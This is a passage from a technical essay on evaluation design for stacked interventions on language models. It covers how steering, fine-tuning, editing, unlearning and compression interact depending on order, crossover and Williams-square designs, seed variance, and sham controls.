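A return to baseline scores is no evidence that an edit is gone. SOLAR's refusal rate was 60% originally and 62% after steering and supervised fine-tuning, and its answer length also returned to within two tokens of the original, but over 98% of each edit was still in the weights.

The unsteered controls show carryover that the preservation scores alone do not. Glass and colleagues gave the original SOLAR the same supervised fine-tuning as the steered copy. The original's refusal rate rose from 60% to 79%, while the steered copy ended 17 points lower, at 62%. Preservation for this model is −0.04, which suggests that none of the steering remained, but only because the score compares the fine-tuned steered copy with the original before fine-tuning. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used 100 prompts and one training run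 for each copy.

Supervised fine-tuning raised refusal by an average of 4 points in the unsteered copies of the five models and 55 points in the steered copies. A team that tested OpenOrca's effect on refusal using only a steered checkpoint would overestimate it more than tenfold.

It is also unclear how such a model would respond to a second round of steering. Glass and colleagues expect that the old direction no longer controls the recovered refusals, so removing it again would do little, but they did not test this. If they are right, an evaluator could mistake an effect of the earlier edit for a weakness in the new one.

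The study can't show whether supervised or reinforcement training weakens steering more, because the two used different data and settings. Supervised training ran for 1,024 steps on examples that included outright refusals. Reinforcement training ran for about 420 steps at a tenth of the learning rate and penalised harmful answers only indirectly. Glass and colleagues attribute the losses to how strongly the training data opposed the steered behaviour. That fits the results for refusal, but they did not test it by varying the share of refusals. SOLAR's loss of brevity is harder to explain this way.

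Their check on random variation is also limited. They repeated one condition five times and got refusal rates between 13% and 16%, but it was a reinforcement condition in which refusal had hardly changed. Results after supervised fine-tuning, where the large changes occurred, may vary more. They also did not test adapters, compression or models above 14 billion parameters.

### Vectors from an earlier checkpoint

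A steering vector computed before a fine-tune may no longer fit the model afterwards. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed the refusal direction at successive checkpoints during instruction tuning of three models. The direction drifted gradually in all three, with the largest shift early in training.

Drift weakens a steering vector but does not necessarily make it useless. Suppose, for illustration, that the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Steering along the old one then gives 80% of the intended push, plus a perpendicular push 60% as large as the intended one, which may affect other behaviours. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same models. In most cases, a vector from another version gave a worthwhile part of the gain from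 the model's own vector.

Fine-tuning can also change which layer is best for steering. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took the refusal direction from the original Llama 2 7B chat model and wrote it into a copy fine-tuned on medical data, at the layer where the copy's own refusal direction now lay. The score for an automated jailbreak attack fell from 31 to 4, so the original direction still worked at the new layer.

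If a steering vector computed before fine-tuning works poorly afterwards, the fine-tune may have made the behaviour harder to steer, or the vector may no longer suit the changed model. Evaluators can distinguish these causes by also testing a vector computed on the current checkpoint. If only the new vector works, the old one was out of date. Evaluators should report which vector they used, because a developer who plans to ship a fixed vector needs the result for the old one.

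### Several vectors at once

If a hook from one intervention is still active when the next begins, the evaluator measures the combined effect of two vectors. Adding vectors at the same layer gives the same total in any order, as *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes, but the total may not have the effects that each vector has on its own.

The effect of a leftover steering vector on the next one depends on the angle between them. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.46 between its vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between those for concise and expert. If all four have length 1 and are applied at equal strength, adding the first pair pushes the model 1.46 units along each direction, and adding the second pair pushes it only 0.55. A leftover vector could therefore inflate the next result by almost half or hide almost half of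 it. When the lengths differ, the longer vector can dominate the sum.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that combining steering vectors worked when they were nearly at right angles, as for language and jailbreaking, and became less reliable as the vectors grew more similar. Even vectors at right angles in activation space may not affect behaviour independently, because later layers process their sum nonlinearly.

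One remedy brings order back in. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes removing from the second vector whatever part points along the first:

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂·d₁) d₁

Here d₁ is the first vector scaled to length 1. The method leaves the first vector unchanged and removes the second vector's component along d₁, so swapping their order produces a different combined vector. An evaluator who uses this method should record which vector came first, even though both act at the same time.

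## How much the order of interventions changes the result

Applying the same interventions to a model in a different order can change the result, even with the same data and settings. The difference ranges from almost nothing to the complete loss of the earlier intervention's effect. A short formula gives the size of the difference for very small training steps, but evaluators usually have to measure it for full-sized interventions.

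### Two training steps in opposite orders

A plain training step changes the weights θ by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Suppose interventions A and B each take one step from the same starting weights θ₀. If A goes first, B's step starts from slightly different weights, where B's gradient is no longer exactly g_B. It is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The matrix H_B, called the Hessian, describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. The two end points are therefore

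θ_AB = θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

θ_BA = θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

and subtracting one from the other gives

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that the remaining error is at most proportional to η³ when the losses are smooth enough.

A model with a single weight is enough to check the formula. Let A's loss be (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1, and B's loss be (θ + 1)²/2, which is lowest at −1. The gradients are θ − 1 and θ + 1, and both Hessians are 1. If the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, A's step moves it to 0.1, and B's step then moves it to 0.1 − 0.1 × 1.1 = −0.01. In the opposite order, the weight moves to −0.1 and then to 0.01. The formula gives 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02, which equals the A-first result minus the B-first result. In each order, the weight ends slightly closer to the minimum of the loss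 used in the last step.

Order sensitivity depends on the test as well as the pair of interventions. On A's own loss, the model that took A's step last scores 0.49 and the other scores 0.51. On a test that measures θ²/2, the two models score the same. A low value on one test is therefore little evidence of a low value on another.

Order makes no difference if each intervention leaves the other's gradient unchanged, as when the two train separate weights that do not interact. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) extends this to whole training runs on several kinds of text. If the order of any two kinds made no difference, the result would depend only on the amount of each. According to the paper, real training probably does depend on order.

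### Optimizers with memory

A plain gradient step uses only the current gradient, while AdamW, the standard version of Adam for fine-tuning, also uses running averages of earlier gradients. A second paper by Sweeney, *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), shows that such memory generally makes the effect of order proportional to the learning rate η instead of η². Because η is small, this usually makes the effect much larger.

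Momentum, a running average of gradients, is enough to make the order matter. Suppose each step uses an average made of 90% of the old average and 10% of the new gradient. Over two steps, the first gradient contributes 10% and then 9%, while the second contributes only 10% before training stops. The earlier gradient therefore counts for more, whichever intervention it came from. The table applies this to the one-weight example, starting from an average of zero.

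| Learning rate | Gap between orders, plain steps | Gap between orders, momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.0178 |
| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0090 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |

At the lowest learning rate, the gap is nine times as large with momentum. Momentum also reverses the gap's direction, so the weight ends closer to the first step's target. In a longer run with the same momentum, the imbalance mostly affects the last twenty or so steps, since earlier gradients have had time to take almost their full effect.

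Sweeney tested the prediction on Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model. The effect of order grew as the learning rate to the power 1.99 without a running average and 1.00 with one. For AdamW, the power was also close to 1.

Resetting the optimizer between interventions should remove most of this extra effect. In the one-weight example, clearing the average before the second step cuts the gap at a learning rate of 0.1 from 0.0178 to 0.0002. The remaining gap comes from the curvature term in the first formula, which resetting the optimizer does not remove. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They gave two copies of a classifier slightly different versions of one batch of images, then trained both on the same second batch. The copies' predictions moved further apart during the second stage, more so with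 stronger momentum, and this effect collapsed when the optimizer was reset between stages. Each stage lasted at most six steps, so the experiment does not cover residues that a long fine-tune leaves in the weights.

Evaluators who branch still face a related problem, because the order of examples within a single fine-tune is also arbitrary. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random shuffles of each, and compared the models' prediction loss on held-out text. The last column below shows how many runs give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the mixtures, which the paper calculates as 15.7 × (spread / gap)².

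| Learning rate | Average gap in loss | Spread from shuffling | Single comparisons that contradict the average | Runs needed per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.0013 | 0.0042 | 43.7% | 174 |

At the highest learning rate, an evaluator with one run per mixture would pick the wrong mixture almost half the time. The gaps are tiny, so this matters only for close comparisons. But an evaluator who runs A then B once and B then A once could easily mistake the same noise for an effect of order. The theory covers only a short stretch of training, and repeated reshuffling can average out part of the effect over a long run.

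### Editing, unlearning and compression in both orders

The 2024 preprint by Kolbeinsson and colleagues has the broadest set of measurements, covering 417 combinations of interventions, mostly on Llama 3 8B. The interventions came from three families: knowledge editing, compression and unlearning. Knowledge editing, which changes a model's answers to particular questions, was done by fine-tuning the full weights of some layers, by fine-tuning low-rank adapters, or with MEMIT, which computes a targeted change to a few layers. The compression methods were Wanda and SparseGPT, which set some weights to zero, and GPTQ and AWQ, which quantize the weights. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent; gradient difference, which adds a term to preserve performance on other text; and RMU.

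Besides order sensitivity, the preprint gives each pair an order-free error, which is the error that remains in the better order. If s_AB and s_BA are the scores on one test after the two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better, then

order-free error = 1 − max(s_AB, s_BA)

The preprint's formula for order-free error uses the lower score, but its verbal definition and tables use the higher one. When the experimenters vary a setting such as the amount of compression, each order gives a curve instead of a single score. Order-free error is then the area above the higher curve, and order sensitivity is the area between the two curves.

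When MEMIT edited the model first and Wanda then removed 25% of the weights, the edit success score was 70.11%. In the opposite order, it was 94.59%. The order-free error, which remains even in the better order, is 1 − 0.9459 ≈ 0.05. The order sensitivity, which is the difference between the two scores, is 0.9459 − 0.7011 ≈ 0.24.

The next table gives the order sensitivity of edit success in percentage points, and the largest difference that order made to MMLU scores.

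| Combined with | Fine-tuning edits | Adapter edits | MEMIT edits | Largest MMLU difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 25% of weights removed | 3 | 8 | 24 | 1 or less |
| SparseGPT, 25% of weights removed | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 or less |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 or less |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 36 | 37 | 3 | 2 or less |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 100 | 48 | 7 |
| Gradient difference | 67 | 56 | 40 | 22 |
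| RMU | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Among unlearning methods, RMU hardly disturbed the edits in either order, while gradient ascent erased them completely when it came second. The better order also depends on the compression method, as fine-tuning edits did better before GPTQ than after it (79% against 44%), but slightly better after AWQ than before it. When compression came first, the experimenters usually had to decompress the model to edit it and then recompress it.

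Order sensitivity can also be low because an intervention fails in both orders. Gradient ascent paired with fine-tuning edits has an order sensitivity of only 7, but the edits succeeded at most 7% of the time in either order. Evaluators need the order-free error, here 0.93, to distinguish this case from two interventions that work well together.

MMLU is a poor measure of these effects. Reversing the order of MEMIT and Wanda changed MMLU by only 0.3 points, but changed edit success by 24. With GPTQ, too, edit success dropped sharply while MMLU barely changed. MMLU did reflect the damage from gradient difference, so a large change is informative, but a stable score is not evidence that order is harmless.

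Sometimes neither order is better overall. The preprint measures unlearning with multiple-choice questions about biological and cyber hazards, on which the original model scored 58% and guessing would give 25%. Gradient difference alone lowered the score to 26%. When adapter edits to 50 unrelated facts followed, all of the edits succeeded, but the hazard score rose to 54%. This resembles the recovery caused by harmless data after an unlearning pass. When the edits came first, the hazard score was 30%, but only 44% of the edits survived. An evaluator who looked only at edit success would choose the order that undid most of the unlearning.

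The exact figures don't transfer well to other models or settings. The order sensitivity of 24 points for MEMIT and Wanda fell to 5 on the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, to 1 on Yi 1.5 9B and to 0 on Mistral 7B. It also nearly vanished on the original model when Wanda removed 35% of the weights instead of 25%, because edit success in the worse order rose from 70% to 85%. Removing more weights should not make the edits more successful, so the 70% probably reflects something particular to the 25% setting. The standard error across ten batches of edits was only 3 points, so a small standard error does not rule out this kind of fluke.

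Results for pairs did not predict results for three interventions either. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied MEMIT, Wanda and RMU in all six orders. On the original model, edit success was 70% after MEMIT and then Wanda, but 99.5% when RMU followed them. On the instruction-tuned model, edit success ranged from 75% to 99% across the six orders. They suggest compressing first, then unlearning, then editing. But unlearning before compression generally worked better in their own tests of pairs, so the advice is at most a starting point.

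### Unlearning after different training orders

These interventions did not include steering, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) later tested the order of four fine-tunes on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each model on the same four datasets, changing only whether the safety data came first, second, third or last, and then applied identical unlearning to the safety data. The table shows the drop in the average log probability of refusals for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, so a higher number means more forgetting.

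| Position of the safety data | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the safety training. Side effects also varied, and the change in accuracy on school maths problems differed by more than 20% between orders. An evaluator who compared unlearning methods on two checkpoints with different histories could therefore credit one method with an advantage that came from the order of earlier training.

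Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear model, that gradient ascent makes differences between two training histories grow exponentially. In the one-weight example, ordinary training on A's loss at a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the gap between two copies by 10% per step, because both move towards the same point. Gradient ascent pushes both away from that point and widens the gap by 10% per step, so the original gap of 0.02 grows to about 2.3 after 50 steps. Their results cover methods that use only the forget set, and adding a retain set may reduce the problem.

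### Safety tuning before and after task tuning

Developers often release a safety-tuned model that others then fine-tune for a task. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared this order with its reverse on the base version of Llama 2 7B. They used three capability datasets (ARC for school science, CQA and CQA2 for common sense) and three safety datasets. In ToxiGen, the model judges whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic. BBQ tests whether it relies on stereotypes, and SaFeRDialogues teaches it to reply gracefully to criticism of unsafe remarks. Each fine-tune lasted 100 steps, and they averaged the results over three seeds.

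Forgetting here is the drop in accuracy on the first task after training on the second. The table gives it in percentage points for both orders, and a negative number means accuracy rose.

| Pair of tasks | Safety lost when the capability task follows | Capability lost when the safety task follows |
|---|---|---|
| ARC and ToxiGen | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| ARC and BBQ | 43.5 | 1.0 |
| ARC and SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 | 0.4 |
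| CQA and ToxiGen | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| CQA and BBQ | 46.9 | 16.9 |
| CQA and SaFeRDialogues | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| CQA2 and ToxiGen | 38.1 | 9.3 |
| CQA2 and BBQ | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| CQA2 and SaFeRDialogues | 4.4 | −1.0 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs, an average of 17.9 points compared with 3.8 for the capability task. Part of this asymmetry comes from measuring losses in raw points. CQA2 has only yes-or-no questions, and the model started at 61%, 11 points above guessing. CQA2 lost two-thirds of that margin when BBQ training followed, while BBQ lost about a fifth of its own margin in the reverse order, so the capability task lost proportionally more in that pair. The pairs of BBQ with ARC and with CQA still show a clear asymmetry.

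Putting safety training last can lower performance on the other task. With CQA and BBQ, it raised the final BBQ score from 51% to 98% but lowered the final CQA score from 71% to 53%.

The losses were uneven across demographic groups, which an average safety score would not show. After every capability task, accuracy on ToxiGen fell most for statements about Muslims, and Jewish and Native American people were also among the five worst affected of 13 groups. The largest gap between one group's loss and the overall loss was 10 points, after training on CQA2. On BBQ, questions about age and disability were consistently among the four worst affected of nine categories.

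Ung and colleagues explain much of the forgetting by the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian describes. If a task's loss rises steeply around the trained weights, a small later change to the weights does more damage. ToxiGen and BBQ had steeper losses than the capability tasks, but SaFeRDialogues, the safety task the model forgot least, did not. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, though that figure is rough because there were so few tasks. A higher learning rate in the second fine-tune also caused more forgetting.

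Retraining on 5% of the safety data, about a hundred examples for ToxiGen or BBQ, restored accuracy almost to its original level, which fits the idea of spurious forgetting. The study used one older model and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the size of the losses may well differ in current models with more extensive safety training. The late-pretraining experiment, in which safety text protected refusal only when it came last, is consistent with the study's findings.

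### Predicting a new pair, and when to run both orders

Sweeney uses the formula for two steps to predict the better order without running either. The method computes the difference H_B g_A − H_A g_B at the starting checkpoint and multiplies it by the gradient of the test loss. The sign of the result indicates which order should give the lower loss. The table shows how often the prediction was right, compared with 50% for guessing.

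| Training | Steps on each dataset | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 98.1% |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20 | 73.1% |
| Preference tuning, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20 | 72.2% |
| Different kinds of text, Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | 81.5% |
| Different kinds of text, Llama 3.2 1B | 50 | 65.3% |
| The original predictor with AdamW | 20 | 57.1% |

At 20 steps, the calculation was about 13 times as fast as trying both orders. But real fine-tunes often run for hundreds or thousands of steps with AdamW, and for those runs the prediction is likely to be little better than a guess. The language-model experiments also trained only a small part of each model. *Commutator Memory* (2026) extends the calculation to the full state of AdamW, including its running averages and step counter, which may improve short-range predictions.

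Some rough expectations are still reasonable for a new pair of interventions. The later intervention usually has the advantage on its own test, gradient ascent is likely to damage whatever came before it, and a high learning rate in the second step makes losses worse. These expectations don't predict the size of the effect, which can vary a lot between similar models, as the results for MEMIT and Wanda show. No published rule covers a steering vector written into the weights before or after an unlearning pass.

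Evaluators don't need both orders if they branch, or if the developer has already fixed the order for release. Running both becomes necessary in these cases:

- The developer plans to apply both interventions and can still choose the order.
- The evaluator wants to claim that two interventions are compatible in general.
- The evaluator has only one working copy and wants to compare A with B.

To compare the two orders of a pair of interventions, the evaluator should use the same batches of data for both orders, start a new optimizer for each intervention, and repeat each order with several seeds to see whether the difference between orders exceeds the variation between seeds. The tests should cover the targets of both interventions as well as general ability. Two interventions have two possible orders, but three have six and four have 24, so for larger sets the evaluator should use a design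 that balances order without running every sequence.

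## Designing the sequence when separate copies are not enough

Branching shows what each intervention does alone, but some evaluations have to apply interventions in sequence. A developer who plans to release a model after four updates needs to know their combined effect. A customer whose provider applies every tuning job to the latest version has no clean copy to return to. Crossover designs from medicine help in both cases, although some of their advantages disappear when the subject is a file that the evaluator can copy.

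### Two interventions in both orders

In the smallest design, AB/BA, some copies of the model receive A and then B, and the others receive B and then A. The first period compares A with B on fresh copies, so it remains a valid experiment whatever happens later, as Liu and Zhang point out. Carryover begins in the second period.

The second period is easy to interpret if the team saves a checkpoint after each step and scores all the checkpoints together. In the earlier invented refusal-rate example, B scores 60 on a fresh copy and 66 after A, so A's carryover is 6 points. A scores 70 on a fresh copy and 71 after B, so B's carryover is 1 point. Four training runs are enough to show both carryovers, apart from random variation.

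Scores from different dates are harder to interpret. Suppose the judge model changes between the two periods and adds 3 points to every later score. B then scores 69 after A, and A scores 74 after B. A led by 10 points in the first period but leads by only 5 in the second. Unequal carryover would explain the smaller lead, but so would a change in the test that made A's effect look smaller. Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, prove that the two sequences alone can't distinguish these explanations.

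Medical researchers accept this risk because a crossover trial needs fewer patients. In a simple case without carryover, it needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many as an ordinary two-group trial, where ρ is the correlation between one patient's two outcomes (Shi and Ye, 2024, *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*). If ρ is 0.8, the crossover needs a tenth as many patients.

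Copies of one checkpoint start out identical, so ρ is probably close to zero, and by the formula a crossover needs half as many copies as branching. But each copy goes through two training runs, so the total number of runs is the same. Branching also lets a team with several different base models compare A and B within each model. The good reasons to use a crossover on language models are that the team wants to study the sequence itself or has no saved copy to branch from.

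A team that has one working copy and cannot restore it can run only one sequence. The team needs at least one more comparable model to try the opposite order.

### Separating carryover from change over time

Adding two more groups solves the problem of the changing judge. In the four-group design, which statisticians often call Balaam's design, each copy receives AA, AB, BA or BB. The table continues the invented example, with the 3 extra points in the second period.

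| Sequence | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 70 | 79 |
| A, then B | 70 | 69 |
| B, then A | 60 | 74 |
| B, then B | 60 | 64 |

The team finds A's advantage in the second period by comparing groups that began with the same intervention. The differences are 79 − 69 and 74 − 64, both 10 points, so A's effect has not shrunk. It finds the carryover gap by comparing groups that ended with the same intervention. Those differences are 79 − 74 and 69 − 64, both 5 points.

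The two estimates of the gap can differ because a residue's effect may depend on what follows it. Penn State's *Higher-order Carryover Effects* calls this complex carryover. It is plausible in language models, because they relearn the same data faster than they learn something unrelated. If the AA group had scored 83 instead of 79, the estimates would be 9 and 5 points, and the team would know that A's residue helps A more than it helps B. Jiang and Ding show that each estimate is unbiased even then.

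The four groups give the difference between the two residues, but not the size of each. The BB group's scores rise by 4 points, but the team can't tell from them that 3 points came from the judge and 1 from B's residue. The team needs an untouched copy to separate the two.

*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (Guo and Deng, 2015) proposed the same four groups for testing website changes at Microsoft, with the existing site as one of the two conditions. The precision of this design lies between that of a crossover and that of an ordinary two-group test. Reed (2011) notes in *Extension of Grizzle's Classic Crossover Design* that the AA and BB groups contribute little to the comparison of A with B if there is no carryover.

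The design takes eight training runs, or six if the team saves the checkpoint after the first step and runs both continuations from it. It suits systems that change during the evaluation, such as a hosted model whose provider keeps updating the software. A team that can save every checkpoint and score them all on the same day can measure the carryover with less compute by using AB/BA.

### Adding a third period

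Another solution keeps two sequences but repeats the second intervention in each, giving the ABB/BAA design. Suppose the judge adds 3 points in the second period and 5 in the third.

| Sequence | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B | 70 | 69 | 66 |
| B, A, A | 60 | 74 | 81 |

Reed's estimate of A's advantage doubles the first score in each sequence and subtracts the other two. This gives 140 − 69 − 66 = 5 for the first sequence and 120 − 74 − 81 = −35 for the second. Their difference is 40, and a quarter of that is 10, the correct answer. The judge's changes cancel because they affect both sequences equally. The residues cancel because each sequence includes one from A and one from B. Using only the first two periods would give 7.5.

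The last two periods give the carryover gap. The score falls by 3 points in the first sequence, where B's residue replaces A's, and rises by 7 in the second, where the opposite happens. Half of the 10-point difference is 5. (Reed also prints a formula for the gap, but it leaves in part of the difference between A and B and would give 1.7 here.)

ABB/BAA takes six runs, and if the budget runs out early, the first two periods still form an ordinary AB/BA design. ABA/BAB also separates the effects and suits a team that wants to know whether A's result can be repeated after B, but Reed cites work showing that ABB/BAA is more efficient.

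Both designs assume that a residue lasts for one period. This is usually reasonable in drug trials, and Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* advises that longer effects are usually negligible if the one-period effect is. The assumption is riskier for a model because weights, unlike drug levels in the body, change only when someone changes them. Glass and colleagues found almost all of an embedded steering edit still present after further training. If both residues in the example lasted at full strength into the third period, Reed's estimate would fall from 10 to 8.75.

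### Williams squares for four interventions

With four interventions there are 24 possible orders. A Williams square uses only four of them, chosen so that each intervention appears once in every position and immediately follows every other intervention exactly once. Penn State gives this one:

| Copy | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | D | A | C |
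| 3 | C | A | D | B |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |

A simpler square, ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, also puts each intervention in every position. But B comes right after A in three of its four sequences, and A never comes right after B. Suppose A's residue adds 6 points in the next period and the other interventions leave none. In the simpler square, the residue raises B's average by 4.5 points and leaves C and D unchanged. In the Williams square, it raises the averages of B, C and D by 1.5 points each.

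Comparisons among B, C and D are then fair, but A still looks 1.5 points worse against each of them than it should, because no intervention follows itself in a Williams square. The team can remove this bias by repeating the last intervention in each sequence, giving ABCDD, BDACC, CADBB and DCBAA. Each intervention then also follows itself once, so A's residue raises all four averages by the same 1.2 points. This takes 20 runs instead of 16, and it works only if A's residue affects a second application of A as much as it affects B, C and D.

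To build a square for an even number n of interventions, the designer writes the first sequence as 1, 2, n, 3, n − 1 and so on. Adding 1 to every entry in a sequence gives the next one, with n becoming 1. SAS's *The PLAN Procedure*, which attributes the method to Williams (1949), starts its six-treatment example with 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4. The designer should assign the numbers to interventions at random. An odd number of interventions needs two squares, so the design for three interventions consists of all six orders.

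### Counting the training runs

A team that tries every order can save the checkpoint after each step and reuse it for every sequence that starts with the same steps. Three interventions then need 3 first steps, 6 second steps and 6 third steps, or 15 runs. Four interventions need 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 runs. The table compares the designs, counting one run for each step.

| Interventions | Branched | Every ordered pair | Williams design | Every full order |
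|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 1,956 |

The column for ordered pairs describes a design that medical researchers can't use. The team applies each of four interventions to a fresh copy, saves the results, and applies each of the other three to a copy of each saved checkpoint. This takes 16 runs, the same as a Williams square, but every pair starts from the original checkpoint, whereas some pairs in a Williams square follow one or two earlier interventions. The ordered-pairs design is better for finding which pairs interfere. A Williams square is better when the team can't save intermediate checkpoints or will release a model that has received all four interventions, since each of its sequences ends with such a model.

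Any further training used as a washout adds runs, and repeating a design multiplies its total. With five repeats, the designs for four interventions take 20, 80, 80 and 320 runs.

Reusing checkpoints saves money but makes the results less independent. If several sequences start from the same run of A, and that run happens to be unusually strong, it will affect all of them. A true repeat starts from the original checkpoint and uses new random seeds at every step.

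### What counts as a subject

In a drug trial, ten blood tests on one patient count as data from one subject. Similarly, when an evaluation collects thousands of answers from one language model, the answers and prompts are not separate subjects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists treating them as separate among the threats to valid research with language models. It gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, and gets confidence intervals that are too narrow.

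Several answers to one prompt are not independent measurements of the model, because they share the prompt's topic and difficulty. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore treats all answers to a prompt and its paraphrases as one unit. Counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold for one of its measurements.

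Grouping by prompt gives a sound estimate of how precisely the test measures one trained model, but it doesn't measure how much the model would differ if someone ran the same fine-tune again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured this with a Qwen model that they fine-tuned to reason in Greek. They trained the same configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the spread came from training.

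The first two runs used identical interventions, yet their results differed by 7.5 points. If we treat each question as an independent right or wrong answer, the standard error of that difference is about 2.0 points, so the difference is nearly four standard errors. Someone who mistook the runs for two different interventions and applied an ordinary significance test would conclude with near certainty that one works better.

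The next table shows how adding prompts or training runs affects a comparison of two interventions. It assumes an average score of 76%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points between training runs (as in the Greek experiment), and different prompts for each run.

| Runs per intervention | Prompts per run | Standard error, counting every prompt as a subject | Standard error, including variation in training |
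|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely improves the actual precision of a single run. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over five runs nearly halves the error, although the mistaken calculation shows no benefit.

To find out how many runs a study needs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula:

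n ≈ 2 · (3.24 · σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of runs per intervention, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference. The factor 3.24 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With σ at 4.4, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs per intervention, and a difference of 3.2 points needs about 40. These figures are rough because σ was estimated from only three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. Even so, the seed test overturned five conclusions already written down.

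Some measures vary much less. In all three Greek runs, the model reasoned in Greek, and its typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Because variability differs by measure, a few pilot runs on the actual outcome measure are worthwhile before a team commits to a large design.

Refusal is one of the measures that vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tune with five seeds and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of them, depending on the seed. A team that ran each intervention once could easily mistake a gap of this size for carryover.

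To support a claim about language models in general, the team needs several base models as well as several seeds. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 separately pretrained models the same safety training, each with two seeds, and measured how often the 150 resulting models failed to refuse harmful requests. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. All three estimates have wide intervals, but repeating only the safety training would clearly have missed much of the variation.

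Comparing A and B on the same base model removes part of this variation, because both start from the same refusal rate, but it doesn't remove differences in how base models respond to A and B. For a claim about base models in general, each base model therefore counts as one subject, and running more seeds on it makes its result more precise.

### Sham fine-tunes

If B scores differently after A than on a fresh copy, the cause may be what A taught the model or the effect of training itself. A sham fine-tune like the one in the unlearning example separates these causes if it replaces A before B and uses A's settings. If the team tries to undo A before applying B, it needs to apply the same undo step to the sham.

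Suppose B scores 60 on a fresh copy, 62 after the sham and 66 after A. The total carryover is 6 points. Any training would have caused about 2 of them, and the other 4 are specific to A. Without the sham, the team would attribute all 6 to A's content.

Fraser and colleagues used a different kind of sham to find out why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety. They took two ordinary instruction datasets, replaced the human answers with the Llama model's own, and trained the model on the result. It then complied with unsafe requests only slightly more often than the original model, and far less often than after training on human answers. The new content or format was therefore the main cause, and the mechanics of training contributed little.

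Sham training on a model's own answers gives it little to learn, so the weights may move less than they would under A in the same number of steps. Unrelated human text changes the model more, but it may also teach a format that affects the test. A team that has the resources should run both shams and report how far the weights moved in each.

Other kinds of training and steering need their own sham controls. For reinforcement learning, the control can receive random rewards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used such a control when they trained their model to finish with a correctly formatted answer. The share of answers that lacked the required line fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards and stayed flat with random ones. For steering, the obvious control is a random vector of the same length, and for unlearning, it is a pass on a forget set unrelated to the test.

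### Baselines and drift controls

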